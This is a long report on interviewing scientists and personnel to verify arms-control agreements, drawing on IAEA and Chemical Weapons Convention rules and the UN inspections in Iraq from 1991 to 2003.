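# Interviewing Scientists and Monitoring Personnel to Verify International Agreements

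## What inspectors can learn from people

Verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement are keeping to it. The parties may inspect one another or give the job to an organisation such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes are not contributing to weapons programmes. The body that does the checking is the inspectorate, and the state it checks is the inspected state.

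Most inspection work concerns objects. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried a missile banned under a 1987 treaty. Under the model agreement for states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and report how much of it is missing from the accounts in each area of a plant, with the margin of error (text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *IAEA Safeguards*, 2026). Seals and cameras support the measurements.

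The parties do not need certainty and could not get it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, call the aim "sufficient confidence", a political judgement that depends on the parties' relations, their record and the consequences of a violation. They also distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything a state lists is accurate, and a complete one, which leaves out nothing relevant. Measurement can do much to establish correctness. Completeness is harder to establish because inspectors can count only what they know about. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed the IAEA how far its safeguards (its system of checks) had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities.

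Mayhew and colleagues describe a "classic verification toolkit" of sensors, tags and seals, data exchanges, and satellites and other national intelligence systems. The toolkit does not include interviews, but inspectors have relied on them because objects and documents leave gaps in what they can learn.

### What sites and documents leave out

People can tell inspectors what equipment is for when the equipment itself doesn't show it. A dual-use machine, one with both civil and military uses, looks the same in either use, but the person who ordered it knows its intended purpose. Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, points out that much of the research needed to turn nuclear material into a weapon can be done without any nuclear material, so a search for radioactive traces may find nothing. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote the study to argue for giving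 inspectors more power.

People can also reveal undeclared sites. Inspectors can only put cameras in places they already know about, but an electrician who wired a hidden laboratory can tell them where it is. The alternatives are slow. Goldschmidt explains that under the rules the IAEA adopted in 1997, inspectors who go to a location of their own choosing may at first only take environmental samples. The results take months, and inspectors may make a visual inspection only if the results don't settle the question.

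The gaps that inspectors talk about most are history and skill. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former IAEA staff recall a drawing of an Iraqi centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The inspection team included some of the world's best enrichment specialists, but they could not make the details fit together. When Iraq finally produced the man who understood the design, he cleared up the confusion in five minutes. The drawing contained nothing false, but it lacked the working knowledge of the people who had tried to build from it.

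Documents can also mislead in ordinary ways. Project reports tend to describe good progress, and Iraq's did too. Only conversations with the engineers showed how little some of them had understood. In another case, inspectors could not believe that two teams with closely related tasks had never worked together, and they suspected concealment. When they eventually brought the teams together, the two groups so obviously disliked each other that the inspector leading the questions decided the story was true. So an interview can clear a state as well as incriminate it, which gives an honest state a reason to allow one.

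These recollections come from people who spent years asking for interviews, and they naturally remember the ones that worked. But selective memory does not easily explain the centrifuge case, in which the specialists had the document and still needed to interview the man.

### Three methods, and one that only looks similar

In an interview, the inspectorate questions a person about a covered project, meaning work that an agreement bans, limits or requires states to declare. The interview is private if no official of the inspected state is present and that state receives no recording. A minder is an official of that state who accompanies inspectors or sits in on their conversations.

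A personnel declaration is a list, given to the inspectorate, of the people who work or used to work on covered projects. Even if every name, employer and date on it is correct, the list may omit the dozen people who matter most.

Movement tracking means following where experts work, live, travel and publish to infer what work is under way. The IAEA already does something similar. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an internal database that collects news reports, social media posts, scientific articles and other open material twice a day, and tags each item with the country and, where applicable, the facility and author. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries by hand. The database is meant to follow nuclear programmes rather than individuals, but it could easily be used for both. If a specialist stopped publishing or appeared at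 an unexpected institute, inspectors would have reason to ask why.

The methods support one another, and none is much use alone. A declaration supplies names for interviews, interviews produce further names, and movement tracking may reveal people whom the declaration left out. Krawec describes how the IAEA compares what states report, what its own inspectors find and what it learns from elsewhere, so that it may catch an error or a lie in one source by checking it against another. Inspectors need to check testimony in the same way. An engineer's account of a test in a certain building becomes much stronger evidence once purchase records or samples from the building agree with it.

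In both interviews and whistleblowing, an insider tells an outsider about a violation, but a whistleblower initiates the contact. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists the two as separate mechanisms for checking limits on AI research. In an interview, the inspectorate chooses the person, the time and the questions, and may choose all three badly. The inspected state also usually knows who was interviewed. Whistleblowers know what they have to tell, choose when to tell it, and may be people the inspectorate had never heard of. Incentives also work differently for them. Scher cites a US securities programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, an inspectorate that relied on whistleblowers alone would have to wait until one came forward.

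### Five conditions for a revealing interview

An interview reveals a violation only if five things are true of the same person.

1. **The person knows.** Secret programmes divide their work, and many of those involved see only a small part. In its early dealings with inspectors Iraq put forward people whom officials had briefed but who, in the words of one former inspector in PNNL's oral history, "did not really know what they were talking about". Their mistakes created false inconsistencies, which cost both sides time.

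2. **The person is on the list.** The inspectorate must have the name, from a personnel declaration or from some other source. Goldschmidt argues that to reconstruct a hidden programme the IAEA needs to know which people and organisations did the research, going back to the year the state joined the treaty.

3. **The person is reachable.** The state has to produce the person, or the inspectorate has to get to the person without its help. Iraq took two years to produce the centrifuge specialist. A former inspector reckons that prompt access to the right people would have reduced about four years of work on the centrifuge programme to about four months.

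4. **The person is willing to speak.** Fear is the obvious obstacle, and it extends to relatives who stay within the state's reach. But some people just do not want to talk. Iraqi officials once apologised repeatedly because a man whom the IAEA had asked for refused to come. When he did come, he spent the whole meeting berating the inspector, who concluded that the anger was real and that nobody had staged it.

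5. **The person is believed.** The interviewer has to judge the account true, and then governments that were not in the room have to accept it. A recording in the inspectorate's hands helps with the second step. A recording in the state's hands makes the fourth condition harder to meet.

Even if each of these five conditions is likely to hold, all five together may not be. If, for illustration, each holds with a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If interviews were independent, interviewing ten such people would raise the chance of at least one success to about 98 per cent. But they are not independent, because a single office in the inspected state may draw up the list, brief everyone on it and choose the minders. If that office leaves the whole secret team off the list, ten interviews are no more useful than one.

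If any of the five conditions fails, inspectors usually hear nothing about a violation, just as they would from an innocent person. An interview that reveals no violation is therefore evidence of compliance only to the extent that inspectors have grounds to think the person would have known of one and told them.

### The legal right to ask

The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview "any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts (Verification Annex, Part II, paragraph 46, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*). Representatives of the inspected state must be present, and they may object to questions they consider irrelevant to the inspection. If the head of the inspection team insists that a question is relevant, the team puts it in writing and the state replies instead of the employee.

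Other paragraphs give the inspected state further advantages in interviews. The state provides or arranges the interpreters (paragraph 26), its representatives may observe all verification activities (paragraph 49), and it receives the final report at once and may attach comments (paragraph 63). In return, inspectors may note in the report any refusal to permit an interview or to let someone answer, and the explanation given. If cooperation falls short, the head of the organisation that runs the inspections must raise the matter with the state (paragraph 64).

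The right helps most with the third of the five conditions. Inspectors at a site can ask to speak to anyone who works there without having a name in advance, and a refusal leaves a record. The right does not protect a frightened witness, because the employer's government is listening. It also covers only the staff of the facility under inspection, not people who have retired, moved on or always worked somewhere else. Inspectors have a wider choice of witnesses when they investigate an alleged chemical attack. Part XI of Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets them interview possible victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. Those people can establish that an attack took place, but few of them will know who made the weapon.

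The IAEA's position is weaker and more disputed. Article XII.A.6 of its founding Statute gives inspectors access at all times to all places and data, and to any person whose occupation involves materials, equipment or facilities under safeguards. State representatives may accompany inspectors if the state asks, provided they do not delay or impede them. But these powers apply only so far as they are relevant to the particular arrangement with a state, and the detailed agreements are about material. Under the model agreement, the IAEA must require only the minimum information it needs and avoid undue interference in a state's nuclear activities.

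After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states may choose to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes the Protocol's additions, which include disclosure of research on the nuclear fuel cycle, inspections at short notice and wider environmental sampling. The Protocol did not add a right to interview people, and Goldschmidt finds no provision in either it or the safeguards agreements that spells out access to them. The one reference to "persons" that he identifies says a state should make every effort to tell the IAEA who is carrying out certain activities at places that may be connected with a nuclear site, but it does not give the IAEA a right to question those people.

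Iran reads the texts the same way. Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, told the Financial Tribune that neither the safeguards agreements nor the Protocol provides for interviewing scientists. In a 2005 report that Goldschmidt quotes, the IAEA nearly conceded the point when it asked Iran for several measures "beyond the formal requirements" of the agreements and the Protocol, including access to individuals. Goldschmidt adds that such a request from the IAEA's governing board does not bind a state unless the UN Security Council backs it.

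Goldschmidt nevertheless thinks that the power exists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards agreements to accord with the Statute, so he argues that an agreement cannot take away a power the Statute gives, and that the IAEA's staff have not felt able to use it. The argument has force, but the power is narrower than he suggests. He quotes Article XII.A.6 without the words that limit it to people who deal with safeguarded items in their work. Those words arguably exclude the person inspectors would most like to meet, a physicist who designs a warhead on a computer and never touches uranium.

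His practical proposal does not depend on winning the legal argument. Once the IAEA had found a state in breach, the Security Council would impose a temporary protocol giving inspectors access to individuals within 24 hours, with their own interpreters and recording equipment. He rated the value of interviews as "very low" when they take place months or years after the request, in a government office, in front of several officials and probably the state's video camera. Inspectors in Iraq had special powers from the Security Council, but one of them recalls in PNNL's oral history that access to individuals was still difficult to enforce.

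### What kinds of evidence exist

Records of past inspections are the most direct evidence on whether interviews work. However, researchers can judge an interview only once they learn the truth from another source, so the records can't show which interviews missed a violation that is still hidden. Cases of scientists who defected, or whom governments jailed or killed, offer some evidence about scientists' willingness to speak, but they can't show how many others kept quiet because of what happened in those cases. Surveys of former weapons scientists cover only those who agree to answer, and respondents may find it awkward to be candid about their work.

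Lie detection experiments have an advantage over inspection records because the experimenter knows who is lying. But they are less realistic, because volunteers rarely have much at stake and no government has rehearsed their story with them.

For AI, the evidence covers how many researchers matter and how governments control them. Estimates of that number depend heavily on who is counted. Restrictions on researchers' travel show what a government can do to its own experts, but they are a poor guide to what it would let foreign inspectors do. Treaties and national laws establish what an inspectorate may demand, but what happens in practice can fall far short of that. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state challenge another's compliance and have inspectors visit any facility there at short notice, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no state has ever requested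 such an inspection.

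## Interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists, 1991–1998

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Until 1998 the two bodies questioned Iraqi scientists, engineers and officials about programmes that their government was trying to hide. Documents and a senior defector later exposed much of what it had hidden, so some of the answers can be checked against what really happened.

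### Powers without privacy

The Council's ceasefire resolution did not specify what inspectors could do, so UN officials drafted the detailed powers and proposed them to Iraq as an exchange of letters. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that Iraq first rejected the draft as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted it that May only under heavy pressure, including an implied threat of force.

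The letters let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy records, take samples and conduct interviews. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, lists these rights in its history, *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007). The list does not include a right to see witnesses alone. The Security Council made that right explicit in November 2002, when it authorised interviews inside or outside Iraq with no Iraqi official present (Silverman, 2002, *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*).

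Interviews became more important as the inspections went on. UNSCOM had expected to check Iraq's declarations and destroy what they listed, but the declarations were so unreliable that its work turned into investigation. After August 1995 it put more effort into interviews and document searches and developed specific procedures for them. A 1999 United Nations report lists interviews among the five main forms of UNSCOM's work.

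### How the interviews ran

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a frank chapter of the history, reviews the inspectors' own mistakes. It distinguishes interviews from the conversations inspectors had with managers during site visits. Inspectors sometimes gave notice of interviews so that the right people would be available, but this also gave Iraq time to prepare its witnesses, and Iraq did not always send the people they had requested. At the sites, according to Tucker, teams could generally interview only a few senior engineers and technicians.

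Many inspectors asked vague questions, hoping that a revealing answer would give them a lead. UNMOVIC concludes that this did not work. Most UNSCOM inspectors took part in only one or two inspections, after a week's training at most. An Iraqi scientist who had been answering questions since 1991 could therefore face someone who had only just learned the history of the programme. UNMOVIC recommends using interviewers who know the subject in detail and writing a plan of who will ask which question and when.

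The records were poor too. Some audio tapes were unintelligible and some video was almost useless. Inspectors who compared notes after a session found they had understood the same answers very differently. Few interpreters knew both the local Arabic and the science. Tucker treats requests for an interpreter from Iraqis who spoke fluent English as a delaying tactic, but UNMOVIC advises inspectors to assume that witnesses have a right to speak their own language, so that witnesses don't accidentally say something wrong.

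Inspectors tested accounts by questioning several people about the same events and returning to them over the years. Tucker credits important breakthroughs to this persistence, and says that even carefully coached officials sometimes revealed something by accident. But the answers could be hard to interpret. In 1995 UNSCOM tried to establish when Iraq had ordered the destruction of its biological weapons. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), the Iraqis described a spoken order from May or June 1991, but none of them could recall the exact date. They showed inspectors a place where they said they had destroyed missile warheads, then changed their story and could not identify the place with certainty. Such shared vagueness is consistent with either a cover story or honest people trying to remember a spoken order after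 four years.

### What minders did to testimony

Officials of the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that dealt with inspectors, accompanied them on every site visit and videotaped the meetings and interviews. They sometimes stopped plant workers from answering, or pressed the few who spoke English to use an interpreter. Tucker believes the taping made workers less willing to speak freely. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, told Silverman that people were "just terrified to speak". UNMOVIC's inspectors also worried that their own careless questions could lead a witness into a mistake that embarrassed the regime.

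Interviews held without a minder might still have been overheard, because Iraqi agents bugged hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, and infiltrated UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. In August 1995 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, went to Jordan to meet General Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes and had just defected. Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own spies and refused to talk in front of him. Tucker takes the story from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

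None of these accounts compares interviews held with and without minders, so the size of the minders' effect can only be judged from impressions. It was probably largest for junior staff, who had less practice keeping to an official story. Senior scientists may have kept to it even without minders present. Richard Spertzel, UNSCOM's specialist in biological warfare from 1994, told Silverman that he once asked Rihab Taha, a leading figure in the biological programme, why she kept lying when she knew that he knew. She replied that "it is not a lie when you are ordered to lie".

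After Kamel defected, the Iraqi government confirmed to UNSCOM and the IAEA that technical staff had been under orders to withhold information, but it blamed him alone. It wrote that he had also told them to keep the orders from other senior officials. Such orders still apply when no minder is present, and a witness who expects the government to find out what she said has reason to obey them even in a private interview. In 2003, many scientists refused private interviews altogether.

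### Checking answers against other evidence

Iraq could destroy its own records but not those of its suppliers. More than 200 foreign companies had sold it critical technology and materials for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and UNMOVIC rates purchase records among the main tools for checking Iraq's declarations. Most of the companies were reluctant to talk. In *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, a 1997 interview in Arms Control Today, Ekeus explained that UNSCOM had to promise them protection from public exposure.

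UNSCOM used nearly all its methods to investigate Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX. In March 1995 Iraq declared that it had made VX only on a laboratory scale, between April 1987 and September 1988, and had given up because the product was poor and unstable. Papers that UNSCOM recovered that August showed that the work had run from at least May 1985 to December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraqi officials acknowledged a much larger programme only when UNSCOM confronted them with the evidence.

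According to UNMOVIC's analysis of the VX case, purchase data revealed large imports of ingredients, and defectors gave information on how Iraq had put the agent into weapons. Interviews "helped to identify gaps" in the declarations. Sample evidence came last, in 1997, when laboratories found traces of VX breakdown products on production equipment. Inspectors had already established which plant had made the agent.

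Inspectors sometimes found documents that immediately disproved what a witness had told them. Spertzel recalled a search at a university where inspectors had blocked the stairways and caught a man running down with papers under his arm. The man said they were his wife's medical records, but they were critical documents on Iraq's work with ricin, a poison from castor beans.

Iraq also lied about how many long-range missiles it had destroyed in 1991, declaring 89 when the true number was 83. The extra six helped hide that it had been building its own missile engines.

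Iraqi officials tried to work out how much UNSCOM and the IAEA had discovered, then admitted only that much. Tucker says that Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments as a result. The inspectors responded by withholding some of their evidence, a tactic that psychologists have studied in experiments on lie detection.

### The nuclear programme

Iraq started hiding its uranium enrichment work before the first IAEA team arrived. At the Tuwaitha research centre it razed a large test facility and covered the site with earth. American analysts already had images of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not identify them. In June 1991 a human source gave the IAEA's second inspection team information showing that the objects were electromagnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by weight. The technology dated from the 1940s, and hardly any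 American photo analysts knew what to look for.

On 28 June inspectors saw the magnets on lorries heading into a barracks. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out until the cargo had gone. American satellites tracked the lorries to a depot in Fallujah, where the inspectors arrived just as the convoy was leaving. They chased it, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

Iraqi officials had innocent explanations ready for what inspectors found. They said the enrichment plant at Tarmiya was a site for testing high-voltage transformers and the first calutrons were scientific instruments. They gave up these stories gradually, as inspectors disproved them. Evidence of nuclear weapon design came from documents and microfilm that the IAEA's sixth team found at a centre in Baghdad in September 1991. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in the car park for four days before letting them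 leave with the material.

Inspectors uncovered the enrichment and design work through an informant, satellite images and seized documents, while official answers mostly hindered them. Senior scientists became useful later, when inspectors needed to understand what they had found. The clearest example is the specialist who explained the centrifuge drawing. By the time Iraq produced him, inspectors already knew about the centrifuge and had the drawing, so he had little reason to deceive them and they could check what he said.

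Iraqi engineers' claims about their own abilities were harder to judge. The former inspectors in PNNL's oral history thought that some engineers really had understood little. Tucker says that engineers often pretended to be poorly trained so that inspectors would underestimate them. Both accounts may be right about different people. An inspector would have needed a drawing or a machine to tell whether an engineer's confusion was real.

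Some of the weapon plans stayed hidden until 1995. At the end of that September, UNSCOM first obtained information about a special missile that Iraq had been designing to carry a nuclear explosive. Ekeus later described a crash programme, begun in August 1990, to build a single warhead small enough for a missile with a range of over 600 kilometres. He also knew that the two leading missile project managers had disagreed about whether they could do it in time.

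### The biological programme before the defection

Iraq declared no biological weapons programme in 1991. The Iraqis tore down several buildings at the Salman Pak laboratory two weeks before the first biological inspection team arrived that August, and they burned reams of documents. One member of the team concluded that inspectors would get only what Iraq wanted to give them. Iraq then settled on the claim that ten people had done a small amount of defensive research between 1985 and the autumn of 1990.

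The list of names included top officials and technical staff but not the middle managers who would have connected them, so UNSCOM inspectors deduced that Iraq was hiding many of its senior scientists. UNSCOM eventually determined that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme. Inspectors can check a personnel declaration this way without anyone confessing, because an organisation missing a whole layer of staff could not have done the work. The number ten did have some basis, since by Iraq's later account the programme had ten staff at the end of 1985 and kept growing after that.

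Iraq's story convinced some inspectors. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, describes a 1994 report in which inspectors concluded that UNSCOM knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities. The same report ruled out weapons work at Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq said made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide, because the plant lacked proper containment for dangerous organisms. Tucker attributes the mistake to a false assumption that Iraq would protect its workers as a Western country would. Iraq later admitted making thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam.

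UNSCOM made progress in autumn 1994 by comparing Iraq's purchases of equipment and growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply, with their known uses. Western suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of medium in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons but not the other 17.

Iraqi officials replied that the missing medium was for diagnosing hospital patients. They had sent it to four regional clinics, they said, and all four had burned down in riots after the war. The answer was detailed enough for UNSCOM to check, and it failed in several ways:

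- Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of diagnostic medium a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them roughly eighty years.
- The medium was not of the types that hospitals use most for diagnosis, but it would grow anthrax.
- Hospitals buy medium in packets of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened. Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

UNSCOM followed up its review with inspections and interviews with more than 50 Iraqi personnel, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes UNSCOM's view that inspections and interviews led it to a "firm assessment" that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong. The interviews therefore helped establish that Iraq was lying, but UNSCOM already had strong grounds for suspicion when they began. The Middle East Policy Council's *New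 Era Threat* dates the first breakthrough to the discovery of the imports, and Ekeus likewise credited inspections and the analysis of purchases.

Iraq's first admission came as part of a bargain. In May 1995 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told Ekeus that Iraq would address the biological issue in late June if it saw good prospects for an end to sanctions. In a short oral presentation on 1 July, Iraqi officials admitted to an offensive programme that had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied that Iraq had put any agent into weapons.

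Later that month UNSCOM experts went through a draft of the written version with Iraqi staff. They noticed that Iraq seemed to have removed whatever would point to weapons or to military involvement. They also strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing growth medium that UNSCOM had reported in April. The experts advised Iraq not to submit the draft, but on 4 August it submitted much the same account as its full and final declaration.

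### What came out after Hussein Kamel left

Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August 1995. Ten days later Iraq told Ekeus to disregard the declaration of 4 August, and that evening its officials described a much larger programme. They said Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the war. Ekeus did not meet Kamel until after 20 August, when he stopped in Jordan on his way home. The first and most important biological disclosures therefore came from Iraqi officials who expected Kamel to talk, before UNSCOM had heard from him. UNSCOM described what it learned from Kamel only as useful. According to UNMOVIC, he and other senior Iraqis also said that the inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting its banned programmes.

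Ekeus had complained in public that Iraq had not handed over a single document. On 20 August, as he prepared to leave, an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at a farm said to belong to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, inspectors found boxes containing well over half a million pages, most of them on the nuclear programme. Until then Iraq had maintained that it had destroyed all such records in 1991. Staff from the missile projects then told UNSCOM something they had withheld for four years, that they had been ordered to select their most important papers and hand them to the security services.

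UNSCOM's experts returned to Baghdad on 22 August to collect the details. Iraqi officials now said the country had made at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax. They traced the programme from a failed start in the 1970s through its sites and field trials. Much of this history came from people, since the biological papers from the farm seemed to be a fraction of what the programme must have produced. The Iraqis described some studies that were not in the papers, and their accounts of others differed significantly from the written versions. UNSCOM said it could not vouch for the new account before verifying it.

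In the biological case, purchase records showed that Iraq was hiding something large, and interviews helped discredit its explanations. Witnesses gave a fuller history only after the government decided to release one. The defection prompted that decision, although the growth-medium evidence had already forced Iraq to admit part of the truth in July.

### Disbelief after 1995

Years of lying made the later interviews less useful, even when the answers were true. UNMOVIC says it became almost impossible for Iraq to produce evidence that would remove the inspectors' doubts. According to a United Nations report, UNSCOM told the Security Council in 1997 that inspections and analysis had uncovered "the full dimensions" of Iraq's programmes, yet UNSCOM kept pressing for more. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* maintained that the September 1997 biological declaration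 was still false, and that there was evidence of at least 25 more special warheads than Iraq had acknowledged.

In *A Factual Report about Iraq's Implementation of its obligations*, Iraq said that it had delivered a complete biological report in June 1996, after taking all of UNSCOM's comments into account. It said the head of an inspection team then told Iraq that verification might take another six to nine months unless there was a political decision to close the file.

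In 2007, UNMOVIC judged that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 seems to have been accurate, with a few exceptions. For example, Iraqi scientists admitted only in 2004, after the invasion, that they had destroyed biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared. But truthful witnesses could not clear Iraq in the 1990s, because in 1991 it had secretly destroyed weapons and records that inspectors needed to check their accounts.

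Most descriptions of these interviews come from the inspectors. Silverman wrote for a US State Department news service in the months before the war, when the American government was pressing its case against Iraq. UNMOVIC is more self-critical and concedes a strong perception that UNSCOM was under American influence. Iraq complained that inspectors were gathering intelligence for hostile purposes. A scientist who believed this had reason to say little even if he had nothing to hide.

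The setting was also unusual because the Security Council had imposed sweeping inspection powers on a defeated country and backed them with sanctions and the threat of force. Tucker expected inspectors elsewhere to meet similar resistance on a lesser scale, but UNMOVIC warns that many lessons from Iraq may not apply to other countries and that future inspectorates are unlikely to get such powers. Without sanctions and the threat of force, inspectors might still have found that 17 tons of growth medium were unaccounted for, but Iraq would have had less reason to answer questions about them.

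## Private interviews in Iraq before and after the 2003 invasion

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away and left on 18 March 2003, the day before American and British forces attacked. The Swedish diplomat Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. Both bodies had stronger legal powers over witnesses than UNSCOM had started with in 1991. After the invasion, searchers could compare what Iraqi scientists had said, or refused to say, with what was there.

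### What Resolution 1441 allowed

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. It required Iraq to give inspectors immediate and private access to anyone they wished to interview (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). The inspectors could choose the place and format, and they alone decided whether Iraqi officials could attend. They could also hold interviews outside Iraq and help witnesses and their families travel abroad.

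Another paragraph gave inspectors the right to the names of all personnel "currently and formerly associated" with Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, in effect a complete personnel declaration. The Council also asked other governments to suggest people to interview, so an intelligence agency that knew of a specialist could pass on the name.

To back these rights, the Council declared that false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations, and failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach" of its obligations, and recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences". Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, explains that some thought an omission alone was enough to count as a breach, while others also wanted evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

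These duties all fell on the Iraqi state. A letter annexed to the resolution committed Iraq to "facilitate" interviews, but neither the letter nor the resolution required scientists to accept interviews or protected those who did. Inspectors could help a family leave Iraq but could not offer them a country to go to.

### The list of names

Blix asked for the names on 12 December. Iraq delivered more than 500 by the end of the month, according to UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002). Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, counted 117 people from the chemical programme, 120 from the biological programme and 156 from the missile programme. The other hundred or so were presumably nuclear staff, who were the IAEA's concern. Blix called the response inadequate because it left out even some people Iraq had named in its own earlier declarations.

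In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Blix (2003) compared Iraq's list of about 400 names with the more than 3,500 people whom UNSCOM had interviewed or knew about from documents and other sources. Iraq had by then added about 80 names.

An inspectorate can test whether a state's declaration is complete by checking it against the names it already holds. If most of those names appear on the state's list, the list probably also includes most of the people the inspectors have never heard of, provided the state doesn't know which names they hold. Iraq's list did badly on this test. Its 393 names could have included at most about 11 per cent of UNSCOM's 3,500, and the additions raised that maximum to less than 14 per cent.

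The names missing from Iraq's list are poor evidence that it was hiding people. UNSCOM had already met many of the missing scientists, so leaving them out concealed very little. Iraq's early list of ten biological staff, by contrast, had hidden people whom inspectors didn't yet know. In January 2003, Blix attributed the omissions to a lack of serious effort by Iraq. Iraq may also have listed only the main staff, while UNSCOM's total included anyone associated with the programmes.

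The comparison also could not show whether Iraq had left out people it had recruited more recently, because UNSCOM had collected its names before 1998. If Iraq had restarted a programme, those recruits were the people inspectors most needed to find.

Blix wanted the names partly because they could help Iraq. He argued that if former weapons scientists had moved to civilian jobs, that would give some support to Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended. Iraqi officials had been calling such questions espionage.

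In February Iraq began to supply more useful names. It sent a list of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in the summer of 1991, followed by lists for the biological and missile programmes. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that they could now measure what Iraq had poured into the ground, so witnesses were among the few remaining sources. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, inferred that if Iraq could still identify the participants in such detail, it surely had records of the quantities too.

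### Who agreed to talk

Interviews resumed in December, when the IAEA questioned a scientist at Baghdad's technical university. UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* reported that the inspectors picked an office at random and used no cameras or recorders, but the scientist asked for an Iraqi witness. In January, IAEA officials flew by helicopter to another site for a private interview. The man declined to be interviewed alone, so they questioned him in front of an Iraqi official.

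UNMOVIC would not compromise in this way, and at first it got no private interviews. By 28 January it had asked 16 people for one and none had taken place, according to a joint press statement on the IAEA (2003) website. Blix had given the number asked as 11 the day before. The last two people had each insisted on having a witness.

Iraq had promised on 20 January to encourage people to accept private interviews. Just before Blix and ElBaradei arrived for more talks on 8 February, Iraq told UNMOVIC that three people had changed their minds after refusing. UNMOVIC interviewed them on 6 and 7 February without a witness or a tape recorder. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes two of the sessions, one with a senior scientist that lasted about four hours and one with a missile expert that lasted two and a half. Blix (2003), in *Briefing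 of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, called the three interviews informative but said that nobody had accepted his terms since.

The main obstacle was now scientists' insistence on taping their interviews, since officials can demand to hear a tape that a witness takes home. One senior biologist kept his appointment but declined to be interviewed in UNMOVIC's format. Reuters' *Iraqi scientists have said they will agree to interviews* (2003) quotes a UN spokesman as saying that everyone UNMOVIC had approached since the first three insisted on taping. The IAEA had held five interviews by 18 February. Squassoni credits it with more success in getting private interviews, but the two bodies' counts are not comparable because the IAEA allowed taping and UNMOVIC did not.

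Taping could protect the witness as well as the government. Blix suggested that people might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would object to. A loyal scientist with nothing to reveal would have had good reason to want such proof after a long private conversation with foreigners.

Acceptances of private interviews rose again at the start of March. The totals below come from the January press statement, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), Blix's March briefing and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

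| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | People who had accepted its terms | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 | IAEA |
| Late February | 28 | 3 | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | Blix |
| 17 March | 54 | 14 | Arms Control Association |

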